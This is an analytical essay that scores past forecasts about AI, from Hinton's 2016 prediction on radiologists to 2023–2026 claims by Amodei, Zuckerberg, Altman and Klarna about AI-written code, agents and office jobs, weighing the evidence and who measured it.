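
Carmakers kept pushing back their deadlines for driverless cars because a car has to work almost perfectly before it can drive alone. In radiology, software matched radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, at parts of their work sooner than predicted. Forecasts that it would replace them still failed, partly because American hospitals continued to want more radiologists.

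### What Hinton and Khosla said

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made the best-known forecast at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in the autumn of 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years. He then added a qualification that many later accounts omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already" (quoted in The New Republic).

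He gave the same two figures to Mukherjee (2017) in *AI versus MD* and said he had made the prediction at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology*, on the trade site AuntMinnie, dates his statement to October 2016, while *Should I have become a radiologist?*, by ameyarad, gives 24 November. Even the ten-year deadline has passed, whichever date is correct.

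Hinton was a University of Toronto professor and part-time Google researcher, not an executive, although his Google title was "vice-president engineering fellow", according to the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*. He had no product to sell to hospitals, so salesmanship explains his error less well than it explains some of IBM's or Tesla's.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, shared the stage and did not object. Gans argues that Hinton was an expert on whether software would learn to read images, but that his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what radiologists do all day and who pays them.

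His statement contains or implies three claims. The capability claim is that AI will read scans better than radiologists. The deployment claim is that hospitals will let it do the reading. The jobs claim is that hospitals will soon need fewer radiologists. His advice to stop training them makes sense only if this third claim is true.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had made broader claims four years earlier. In January 2012, in Khosla Ventures' *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, he wrote that eventually "we won't need the average doctor". His clearest dated prediction was that within 10 to 15 years a descendant of Apple's voice assistant Siri would give him a medical opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's, provided that investment continued and the American Medical Association did not interfere. He also thought that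 "medical diagnosis or 90% of it is an easier task than Jeopardy", which IBM's experience with Watson for Oncology did not support.

Khosla's 80 percent figure comes from his Fortune article, *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, which says that "Eventually, computers will replace 80% of what doctors do and amplify their capabilities". He gave no deadline, and the article opens by saying that physicians won't disappear entirely. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, quotes a version ending "within the next decade" and counts it as wrong in 2022. Those words aren't in Khosla Ventures' copy of the January article, which the site cites as its source.

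Khosla later gave dates for radiologists, telling CNBC in 2017 that "The role of the radiologist will be obsolete in five years", according to Health Imaging's *Venture capitalist*. In a later keynote he gave ten years instead, and said any radiologist still practising after that would be "killing patients every day" (AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist*). DOTmed reports that he also extended a five-year forecast about other specialists, including oncologists, to about 15 years.

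Some radiologists objected at once. In November 2016 Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told the specialty's main American conference that AI would augment radiologists, not make them obsolete (RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016)). He also pointed out that interpreting images was only one part of their work.

### Reading scans

In 2017, about a year after Hinton's talk, researchers released CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine Works in Progress, the model detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It could also classify a scan in under a second on one consumer graphics chip. Several companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds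 of diseases. If Hinton meant only that software would outperform radiologists on such tests, his forecast came true about four years early.

These contests are much narrower than a radiologist's work. A radiologist examining a chest CT looks for anything that might be wrong, while a typical model is built to detect one kind of finding, such as lung nodules. Covering even a modest part of a day's scans would take dozens of models, and someone would have to choose the right ones.

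Mousa reports that the models' performance can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals outside their training data. In one study, a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from a single hospital did substantially worse at another. One cause is overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Hospitals also use different equipment and record data differently. Of the models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

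Training sets make the task look easier than it is, because researchers leave out blurred images and cases where experts disagree about the diagnosis. Doctors would most like help with those same cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as haemorrhages because of the bright streaks the staples left on the image.

The human scores in these contests may not be reliable either. Researchers who followed 27 doctors reading mammograms for breast cancer found essentially no correlation between a doctor's accuracy on a standard test set and accuracy with real patients. If that holds generally, a model that outscores radiologists on a test set may not be more accurate than they are in practice.

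Experience with mammography had already given reason for caution. In trials in the 1990s, doctors using early computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, did better than doctors working alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the technology in 1998. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, later paid radiologists an extra $7 per screening mammogram to use it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms.

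The mammography software didn't work nearly as well in ordinary clinics. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for its use.

Part of the trouble was how doctors used the prompts. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with the computer's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without prompts caught 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The software was crude by present standards, so the trial is more useful as evidence of how doctors respond to prompts than of what today's models can detect. Doctors could trust a more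 accurate model even more.

More recent results from breast screening are encouraging. *Some of the AI techniques are so good* (Perrone, 2024) reports an early result from MASAI, a large Swedish trial, in which AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44 percent. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the trial took place within a real screening programme. But radiologists were still involved, and screening for one disease in one kind of image is among the tasks best suited to software.

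Hinton's forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists was partly met. Software outperformed radiologists on narrow tasks by his deadline, but he did not limit the claim to particular diseases, and nobody has shown that software does better across the ordinary range of scans radiologists read. The argument, published in Knowable Magazine in 2026, that he was right about capability and wrong about jobs is therefore too generous on capability. The evidence may lag behind the best current systems, because a developer that retrains an approved model needs fresh approval, so hospitals often use older versions.

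### Use in hospitals

By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices it had cleared. Hinton understated the number in June 2026, putting it at around a hundred. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform.

A product can be cleared without being used. A 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48 percent. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. The New Republic's 2024 article was by a doctor training in radiology, who had one rudimentary AI package on his workstation.

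The Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. One measures kidney volume, which staff used to do by hand. While the clinic was adopting these models, its number of radiologists grew from about 260 to more than 400. This shows that heavy use of AI and rapid hiring can go together, but not that the models created the jobs, since a rich hospital that was expanding anyway could afford both.

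In nearly all of this use, the software assists a doctor. The FDA has separate requirements for software that works alone, and its developers must also show that it rejects any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few products to meet those requirements, checks for diabetic eye disease in adults not previously diagnosed with it. It needs two sharp photographs of the back of each eye, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils them. Radiologists don't normally read those photographs, so IDx-DR took little work from them.

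In 2022, European regulators approved software from Oxipit that writes reports on normal-looking chest X-rays with no doctor involved, according to Fortune (2024). AI executives told Fortune that similar screening was years away in the United States because radiologists were uncomfortable handing over even routine tasks. Those executives sell such tools, and doctors have a better reason than discomfort to be cautious, since models have a record of failing at new hospitals.

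In 2026 Hinton summarised his old forecast as a claim about AI's use in practice, saying he had predicted "that in about 5 years radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore" (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026)). Judged by that version, the forecast was badly wrong, even with the ten years he originally allowed.

### Jobs, training and pay

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in the decade after Hinton's talk, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened". In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open radiologist jobs, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days.

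Hospitals have also kept training radiologists. Diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is slow growth, less than 0.8 percent a year, and a professional body's projection shouldn't carry much weight that far ahead.

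Mousa puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, more than 48 percent above 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year. That increase implies pay of about $524,000 in 2024, so Mousa's figure is probably for pay earned in 2024 and published in 2025. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same decade, so most of the 48 percent was inflation, and real pay rose by about a tenth.

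None of this shows that AI increased the number of radiologists. Demand for scans would have risen anyway, because Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance. Radiologists' combined caseload grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If the number of radiologists grew evenly over the decade, it rose by only about 7 percent in that period, so each handled roughly 17 percent more cases on average. AI may have made some of that increase possible, and longer hours may explain the rest. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, describes his old colleagues as badly burnt out. Hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI, and the employment figures can't rule that out.

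| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists | Late 2021, or late 2026 with his hedge | Better in many narrow tests, unproven across ordinary work | Partly met |
| Hinton, 2016 (as he put it in 2026) | Radiologists no longer read scans | Same | Radiologists still read nearly all of them, some with AI's help | Missed |
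| Hinton, 2016 (implied by his advice) | Hospitals need fewer radiologists | Same | About 10 percent more radiologists, and a shortage | Missed |
| Khosla, January 2012 | Software on a phone gives better medical opinions than the average doctor | January 2022 to January 2027 | No trial has settled it | Open for another month |
| Khosla, 2012 | Computers replace 80 percent of what doctors do | None ("eventually") | Far from it | Can't be scored |
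| Khosla, 2017 | The radiologist's role is obsolete | 2022 | More radiologists | Missed |

### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

Radiologists spend less of their time reading scans than outsiders assume. Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, checking which scan a doctor should order, discussing results and teaching.

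Radiologists' work other than reading scans protects fewer jobs than people often claim. If software did all the reading and everything else took as long as before, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with 64 radiologists for every 100 it has now. It would need 56 percent more scans to keep all 100 busy (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). The 2012 figure also covers only hospital staff. Many radiologists now work from home and probably spend far more of the day reading. A radiologist who reads 90 percent of the time would need ten times as many scans to stay busy.

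The number of scans can rise a great deal because demand for imaging is elastic, meaning that people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper or faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General, radiologists became 27 percent more productive on ordinary X-rays within a year and 98 percent more productive on CT scans, and nobody lost a job. After departments went digital, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent, slightly more than the 56 percent in the calculation above. The increase came mainly from doctors ordering more scans per visit, including whole-body CTs that they had once reserved for exceptional injuries.

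But extra scans create work for radiologists only as long as a person has to read each one. A person still had to after the switch from film, because digital imaging didn't automate interpretation. If AI could read scans alone, demand could double without giving doctors any more reading to do. The demand argument therefore depends on the rules that keep a doctor involved.

Those rules are strict in the United States. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician gives the final reading. Malpractice insurers cover only readings a physician has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". They worry that a faulty program could harm many patients at once, unlike a single careless doctor. Diagnostic mistakes already account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. The maker of IDx-DR gets around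 the problem by promising to compensate clinics if the software errs, provided they used it exactly as the FDA label prescribes.

Regulation explains part of why the forecast was wrong about jobs, but technical limits matter too. Insurers are concerned partly because a model tested at one hospital may perform worse at another. The FDA's demand that software recognise scans it isn't equipped to read is also partly technical, and developers haven't shown that most models are ready to work alone.

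### Early or wrong

Hinton has corrected himself several times. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). By that time he expected radiologists and AI together to interpret most medical images.

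In June 2026 he was more candid, saying that he had underestimated how many more scans people would want and that he "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He had based his idea of the profession on a former student with a medical degree who disliked dealing with people and took a job only interpreting scans. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had meant only image analysis, because if he thought image analysis was the whole job, his advice to stop training radiologists followed from that belief.

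He now calls the forecast "a bad prediction", but says he was "way early" on the narrower claim that AI would take over reading scans. He says AI will eventually read nearly all of them, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones. He now says he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

The defence that Hinton was early is reasonable for the capability claim. Models have improved since 2016, and they can learn from far more scans than any doctor will see in a lifetime. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton said in one talk that he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date to about 2031. His 2023 revision points to 2033 to 2038, or 17 to 22 years after the 2016 forecast. That is 3.4 to 4.4 times his five-year estimate, or about twice his ten-year one. By giving new dates, he has also made the claim checkable again,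 which saying only that he was early would not have done.

Hinton's advice depended on his date being right. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology training and usually one or two more in a subspecialty. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would therefore have started practising around 2026, just as Hinton's ten years ran out, and found a shortage of radiologists and an average salary above half a million dollars. A New Republic writer knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If training programmes had taken the advice, they would have stopped producing new radiologists in the early 2020s, when hospitals were already struggling to find them.

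### Radiology as an argument in 2026

Hospital managers have begun to make claims like Hinton's. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. In the spring of 2026 he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if the system was ready to take on the regulatory challenge (Futurism). He gave breast screening as an example. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) treated this as a near-term possibility, but Katz's statement was conditional and he gave no date for it.

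David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network and sat on the same panel, later said that people had misrepresented his position. He had meant that AI correctly reads 99.97 percent of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a post on the website of Rad AI, the company Chang co-founded. That figure covers only patients with nothing wrong, and a program that called every scan normal would score 100 percent on them. Before letting software clear patients by itself, a hospital would need to know how often it misses the few who are ill.

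Technology executives have started to cite radiology as good news. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a 2026 podcast that people who forecast the end of radiology confuse the task of reading scans with the whole job. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, used radiologists as an example of a job that AI changes without replacing, though he added, "Maybe it will eventually, but not in the last five years." An expert quoted in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* called radiology a bright future the technology industry can point to.

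Huang is right about tasks and jobs, but his company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an obvious interest in reassuring people. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that radiology proves AI adds jobs. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage could account for the growth, and hospitals have barely tried letting software read scans alone.

Gans makes a more careful case. He compares radiologists to a miner's canary, which may die for many reasons but whose survival is good evidence that the air is safe. Radiology looked unusually exposed to AI, so its survival should make people less worried about other jobs. The comparison works only if radiologists have faced the kind of AI that would replace them, and payment rules and insurers have kept it away. Most office workers have no such protection, which matters for the forecasts about office jobs that executives began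 making in 2023. Hinton's own example of a more vulnerable job is the call centre, because cheaper answers won't make people ring up about their bills much more often. Content moderation is already more automated, with machines making 94 percent of decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. Meta, which owns both, doesn't need a licensed professional to sign each decision before it gets paid.

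## Promises about AI agents, coding and office jobs, 2023 to 2026

Hinton's prediction about radiologists had a deadline of five to ten years. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, executives at AI companies have often given deadlines of months, so many of their claims are already resolved. These claims are harder to check than Waymo's ride numbers, because no regulator counts how much code an AI model writes, and the company that made the claim usually does the counting.

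### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told an audience of policy experts when he expected AI to write 90 percent of code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

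The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second was 10 March 2026. Amodei hedged the second prediction more heavily, but within days the press was repeating it without the hedge. In a photo caption, Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code in a year.

He also said programmers would still decide what an app is for, how it fits with other people's code and whether its design is secure. While those tasks remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. Months later he said that if Claude writes 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. That is close to what he said in March, when he also warned that AI would eventually take over the remaining tasks but gave no date.

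### Whose code

Amodei said "the code" without specifying whose. He was answering a question about employment in general, so the natural reading is that he meant all professional software. If so, his prediction was far off.

Nobody has an industry-wide count, but every available figure from around the deadline is far below 90 percent. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 979 people estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Everyone in the survey already used AI at work, so the figure for all programmers was probably lower. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal Science that put AI's share of new American code at about 29 percent, based on Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. That study probably describes code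 from before the deadline, because journals publish slowly.

Google's figures are the best series, though Google measured them itself. AI wrote 25 percent of its new code in October 2024 and 50 percent by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In April 2026 chief executive Sundar Pichai said about 75 percent was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", as quoted in Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*. Google is one of the world's largest software companies and builds its own AI models, yet its share was around half when Amodei's first deadline passed and still below 90 percent a month after the second.

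The more charitable reading is that Amodei meant only code written at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an assessment by the AI safety group Redwood Research about seven months after the prediction, adopts that reading and still concludes that the prediction did not come true. Redwood estimated, from private conversations with Anthropic staff and Amodei's public remarks, that AI wrote about 50 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, and close to 90 percent on a minority of teams.

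An even narrower reading, which counts only selected programmers or companies, makes the claim true from the start. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said AI had written at least 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 intake. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said AI wrote all of his own code.

In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. Benioff asked whhe meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that this was the case on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood objects that he qualified the statement without clearly withdrawing it, so journalists reported the stronger version. In September 2025, he had put Anthropic's share at "70, 80, 90%", a range that meets the prediction only at its top end.

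### What "written by AI" covers

AI's share also depends on which code is counted. Suppose an engineer merges 1,000 lines in a week and AI wrote half of them. She also has AI write 4,000 lines of scripts, which she runs once and throws away. AI's share of her merged code is 50 percent, but its share of all the code she used is 4,500 lines out of 5,000, or 90 percent. Redwood thought that something like this was happening at Anthropic, and that most people who heard the prediction would have taken it to mean merged code.

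By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In a footnote, Anthropic says its leaders had been citing 90 percent or more because they included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80 percent figure conservative, because its tracking system misses some of Claude's work and files generated automatically by other software count as not Claude's.

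Another of Anthropic's figures supports that. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code wasn't Claude's, that fifth would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). People who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing 60 percent more code than before. If they typed as much as in 2024, their share would be one-eighth and Claude's would be 87.5 percent.

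Anthropic probably reached 90 percent, or came very close, by about May 2026. That was at most 15 months after the prediction, so the slip factor on the six-month deadline was at most 2.5. Redwood had guessed 9 to 15 months. Amodei's prediction was late even for his own company, but by much less than Musk's predictions about self-driving.

He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a long trend but too wide to justify deadlines of three to six months.

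Google has since moved away from the measure. In October 2026 Pichai called the 75 percent figure "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He instead reported that in the four weeks after Google introduced a system called Argon, engineers submitted 30 percent more changes, while rollbacks, which undo changes that caused trouble, fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that these numbers don't establish how much of the improvement came from AI. Four weeks is also a short time for counting rollbacks, since engineers may not discover a bad change until a month or two after they submit it.

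### What eight times the code is worth

Anthropic doesn't claim that the 90 percent figure means engineers are ten times as productive. It says its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, made the most careful attempt to convert growth in code into growth in research output. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as code^β × other work^(1−β). He sets β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, at one half. If code rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

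The estimated gain hardly depends on whether extra code can stand in for thinking, planning and writing. If code is a poor substitute, engineers with fast AI shift their time to other work, so it takes a speed-up of about 23-fold per hour of coding to produce eight times the code. They gain a lot because coding now takes so little of their day. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it, and a speed-up of about fivefold is enough. The two cases give gains of 2.75 and 2.91.

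The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by a middle value and uses a model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, which reduces the gain to a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08. Engineers also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of a project's task list. Kwa settles on about 2.5. He says that this is his own opinion, that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the maths but no other human did.

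A gain of 2.5 times would be remarkable, but it applies to one researcher's output, not to the pace of Anthropic's research, which also depends on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by much less than a factor of two. Kwa cites an estimate that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make the whole effort only 1.77 times as fast.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for this kind of estimate because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median guess that AI had quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some of them. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. The trial used older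 tools, and METR's February 2026 follow-up found tentative signs that newer ones save time.

### Agents as colleagues

In January 2025, two months before Amodei's coding claim, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could work as a "midlevel engineer". This is a capability claim about agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without instructions at each one, and he named no test for it.

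Anthropic's description of its own staff suggests a test of Zuckerberg's claim about mid-level engineers. New engineers there carry out tasks specified by someone else, while more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the approach. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026. That was 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, so the rate in late 2025 was about 26 percent. Most employers wouldn't keep a mid-level engineer who failed about three-quarters of the time. The test is harsh, since plenty of mid-level work is routine. The success rates also depend on grading by another copy of Claude. Still, Zuckerberg's claim appears to have been wrong for 2025, though it came much closer to being true within months.

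In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Executives rarely volunteer such admissions, and this one is more credible than a claim of success would be, because he had nothing obvious to gain from it.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes Meta as aiming for levels of AI-written code similar to Google's by the middle of the year. But Meta's target was for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. If all engineers wrote the same amount and the other 35 percent used no AI, Meta could meet this target with AI writing just under half of its code.

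Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a softer prediction the same month, writing that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. Agents did join the workforce in an ordinary sense, as software companies bought coding agents that year and gave them real work. The change in output happened only in places. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times its earlier level, but an AI company using its own product is the most favourable case, and nothing comparable happened in most industries. A rating of "partly met" seems fair.

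### New mathematics and the research intern

Altman's next forecast did better. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He didn't define "novel insights", so one correct and previously unknown result would arguably fulfill the forecast.

Mathematics is a good place to test claims about AI because readers can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, which makes a faulty step very unlikely. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper and judge whether the theorem matters.

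People have to check the rest of the manuscripts, and OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Mathematicians need months or years to referee work on this scale. The Next Web reported that the batch included a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, but such a claim deserves no credit until specialists have checked it. Altman's forecast doesn't depend on the famous results. He was right about mathematics, and about the year, if even a few of the Lean-checked theorems are new. Readers can infer little about the model's reliability from the total of 722 without knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

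In October 2025, Altman announced a more specific goal for OpenAI, which was to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. He said the company might totally fail. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

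Help Net Security reported that, according to the same announcement, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed a human to step in. This doesn't refute the claim, since real interns need help too. But the definition covers tasks that take a few working days, and four to eight hours is only about one. The system presumably needs more help on longer tasks. The figure also leaves out the tasks that failed.

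OpenAI therefore met its goal by its own definition and according to its own data, and nobody outside the company can check either. Its next target, set for March 2028, is a fully automated researcher.

### The first Isomorphic drug trials

Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and also runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2025, he said he hoped Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. It had none in trials by then, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026.

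This estimate was hedged, and starting a trial is a modest milestone, since most drugs that enter trials are never approved. Other companies had already tested AI-designed drugs in people, so the delay reflects more on Isomorphic's planning than on the idea of designing drugs with AI. Companies must finish laboratory and animal tests before giving a drug to humans, and better software doesn't shorten those tests much. Companies also register their trials publicly, so this is one of the few claims here that outsiders can easily check.

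### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

The comparison with 700 agents probably overstated how much work the software did. Chatbots tend to resolve the simplest requests and pass the difficult ones to people. Difficult requests take longer, so handling two-thirds of the chats could easily mean doing less than two-thirds of the work.

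Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, went further that December, saying AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Five months later he told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality" service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that a customer could always reach a human.

Klarna only partly reversed course, though critics often describe a complete reversal. The new hiring started as a small pilot for remote workers, and Klarna kept the assistant. By late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents. Software did take over a large volume of customer service, as Klarna had said it could, but the service got worse, contrary to what the company had claimed. Klarna supplied nearly all of these figures, including the unflattering ones.

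### Entry-level office jobs

Amodei made the best-known forecast about office work in an interview with Axios in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Neither change had appeared in the statistics by May 2026, the earliest date in his forecast, but the forecast runs until May 2030, so the claim is still open.

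The strongest evidence for Amodei's view comes from three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In their August 2026 update, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, the group Amodei was worried about, was 19 percent below that of their peers. But the economists did not find a similar fall across the workforce, which is why the paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

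The 19 percent gap is a difference between two groups, not a count of jobs that AI has destroyed. Many of the exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and beginners are the easiest to stop hiring. Economists can adjust for only some of this. Even if AI caused the whole gap and it extended to every entry-level office job, 19 percent would be well under half the loss Amodei described.

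By contrast, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys on chatbot use to Danish employment records for about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. In a 2025 paper, they found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect larger than about 1 percent. Denmark's records are excellent, but the data end before coding agents were in wide use, and an average over all workers could hide a fall in hiring among the youngest. The Danish and Stanford results can both be true if companies keep their existing staff but hire fewer beginners, because total employment would then barely change for several years while young workers did badly.

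The growth in radiologists' numbers is weak reassurance here, because junior office workers lack the payment and insurance rules that protected radiologists.

### Who keeps the score

Most of the promises since 2023 that appear to have been kept were measured by the company that made them. A company can choose its definition after seeing the results and leave out measures that look bad. Redwood has asked Anthropic to publish the share of its code written by AI in a formal document and explain its method, because Redwood trusts the company's precise written statements far more than Amodei's remarks in interviews.

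Anthropic's written figure of 80 percent was lower than the one its leaders had been using, and a footnote explains why. There is also some outside evidence that programmers are producing far more code. GitHub recorded about one billion code submissions in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also sells AI coding tools, but the load on GitHub's servers is hard to fake. These totals don't show who wrote the code or whether it was any good.

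| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code (all software) | September 2025 | Missed; available estimates mostly between 29 and 50 percent | Academics, a Sonar survey, Google |
| The same, read as Anthropic's code only | September 2025 | Missed; about 50 percent in October 2025, over 80 percent by May 2026 | Redwood (estimate), then Anthropic |
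| Amodei: "may" be essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, though hedged; Google at about 75 percent in April | Google, Anthropic |
| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Probably missed | Anthropic, for its own model |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met, mostly in software | The companies that sell or use them |
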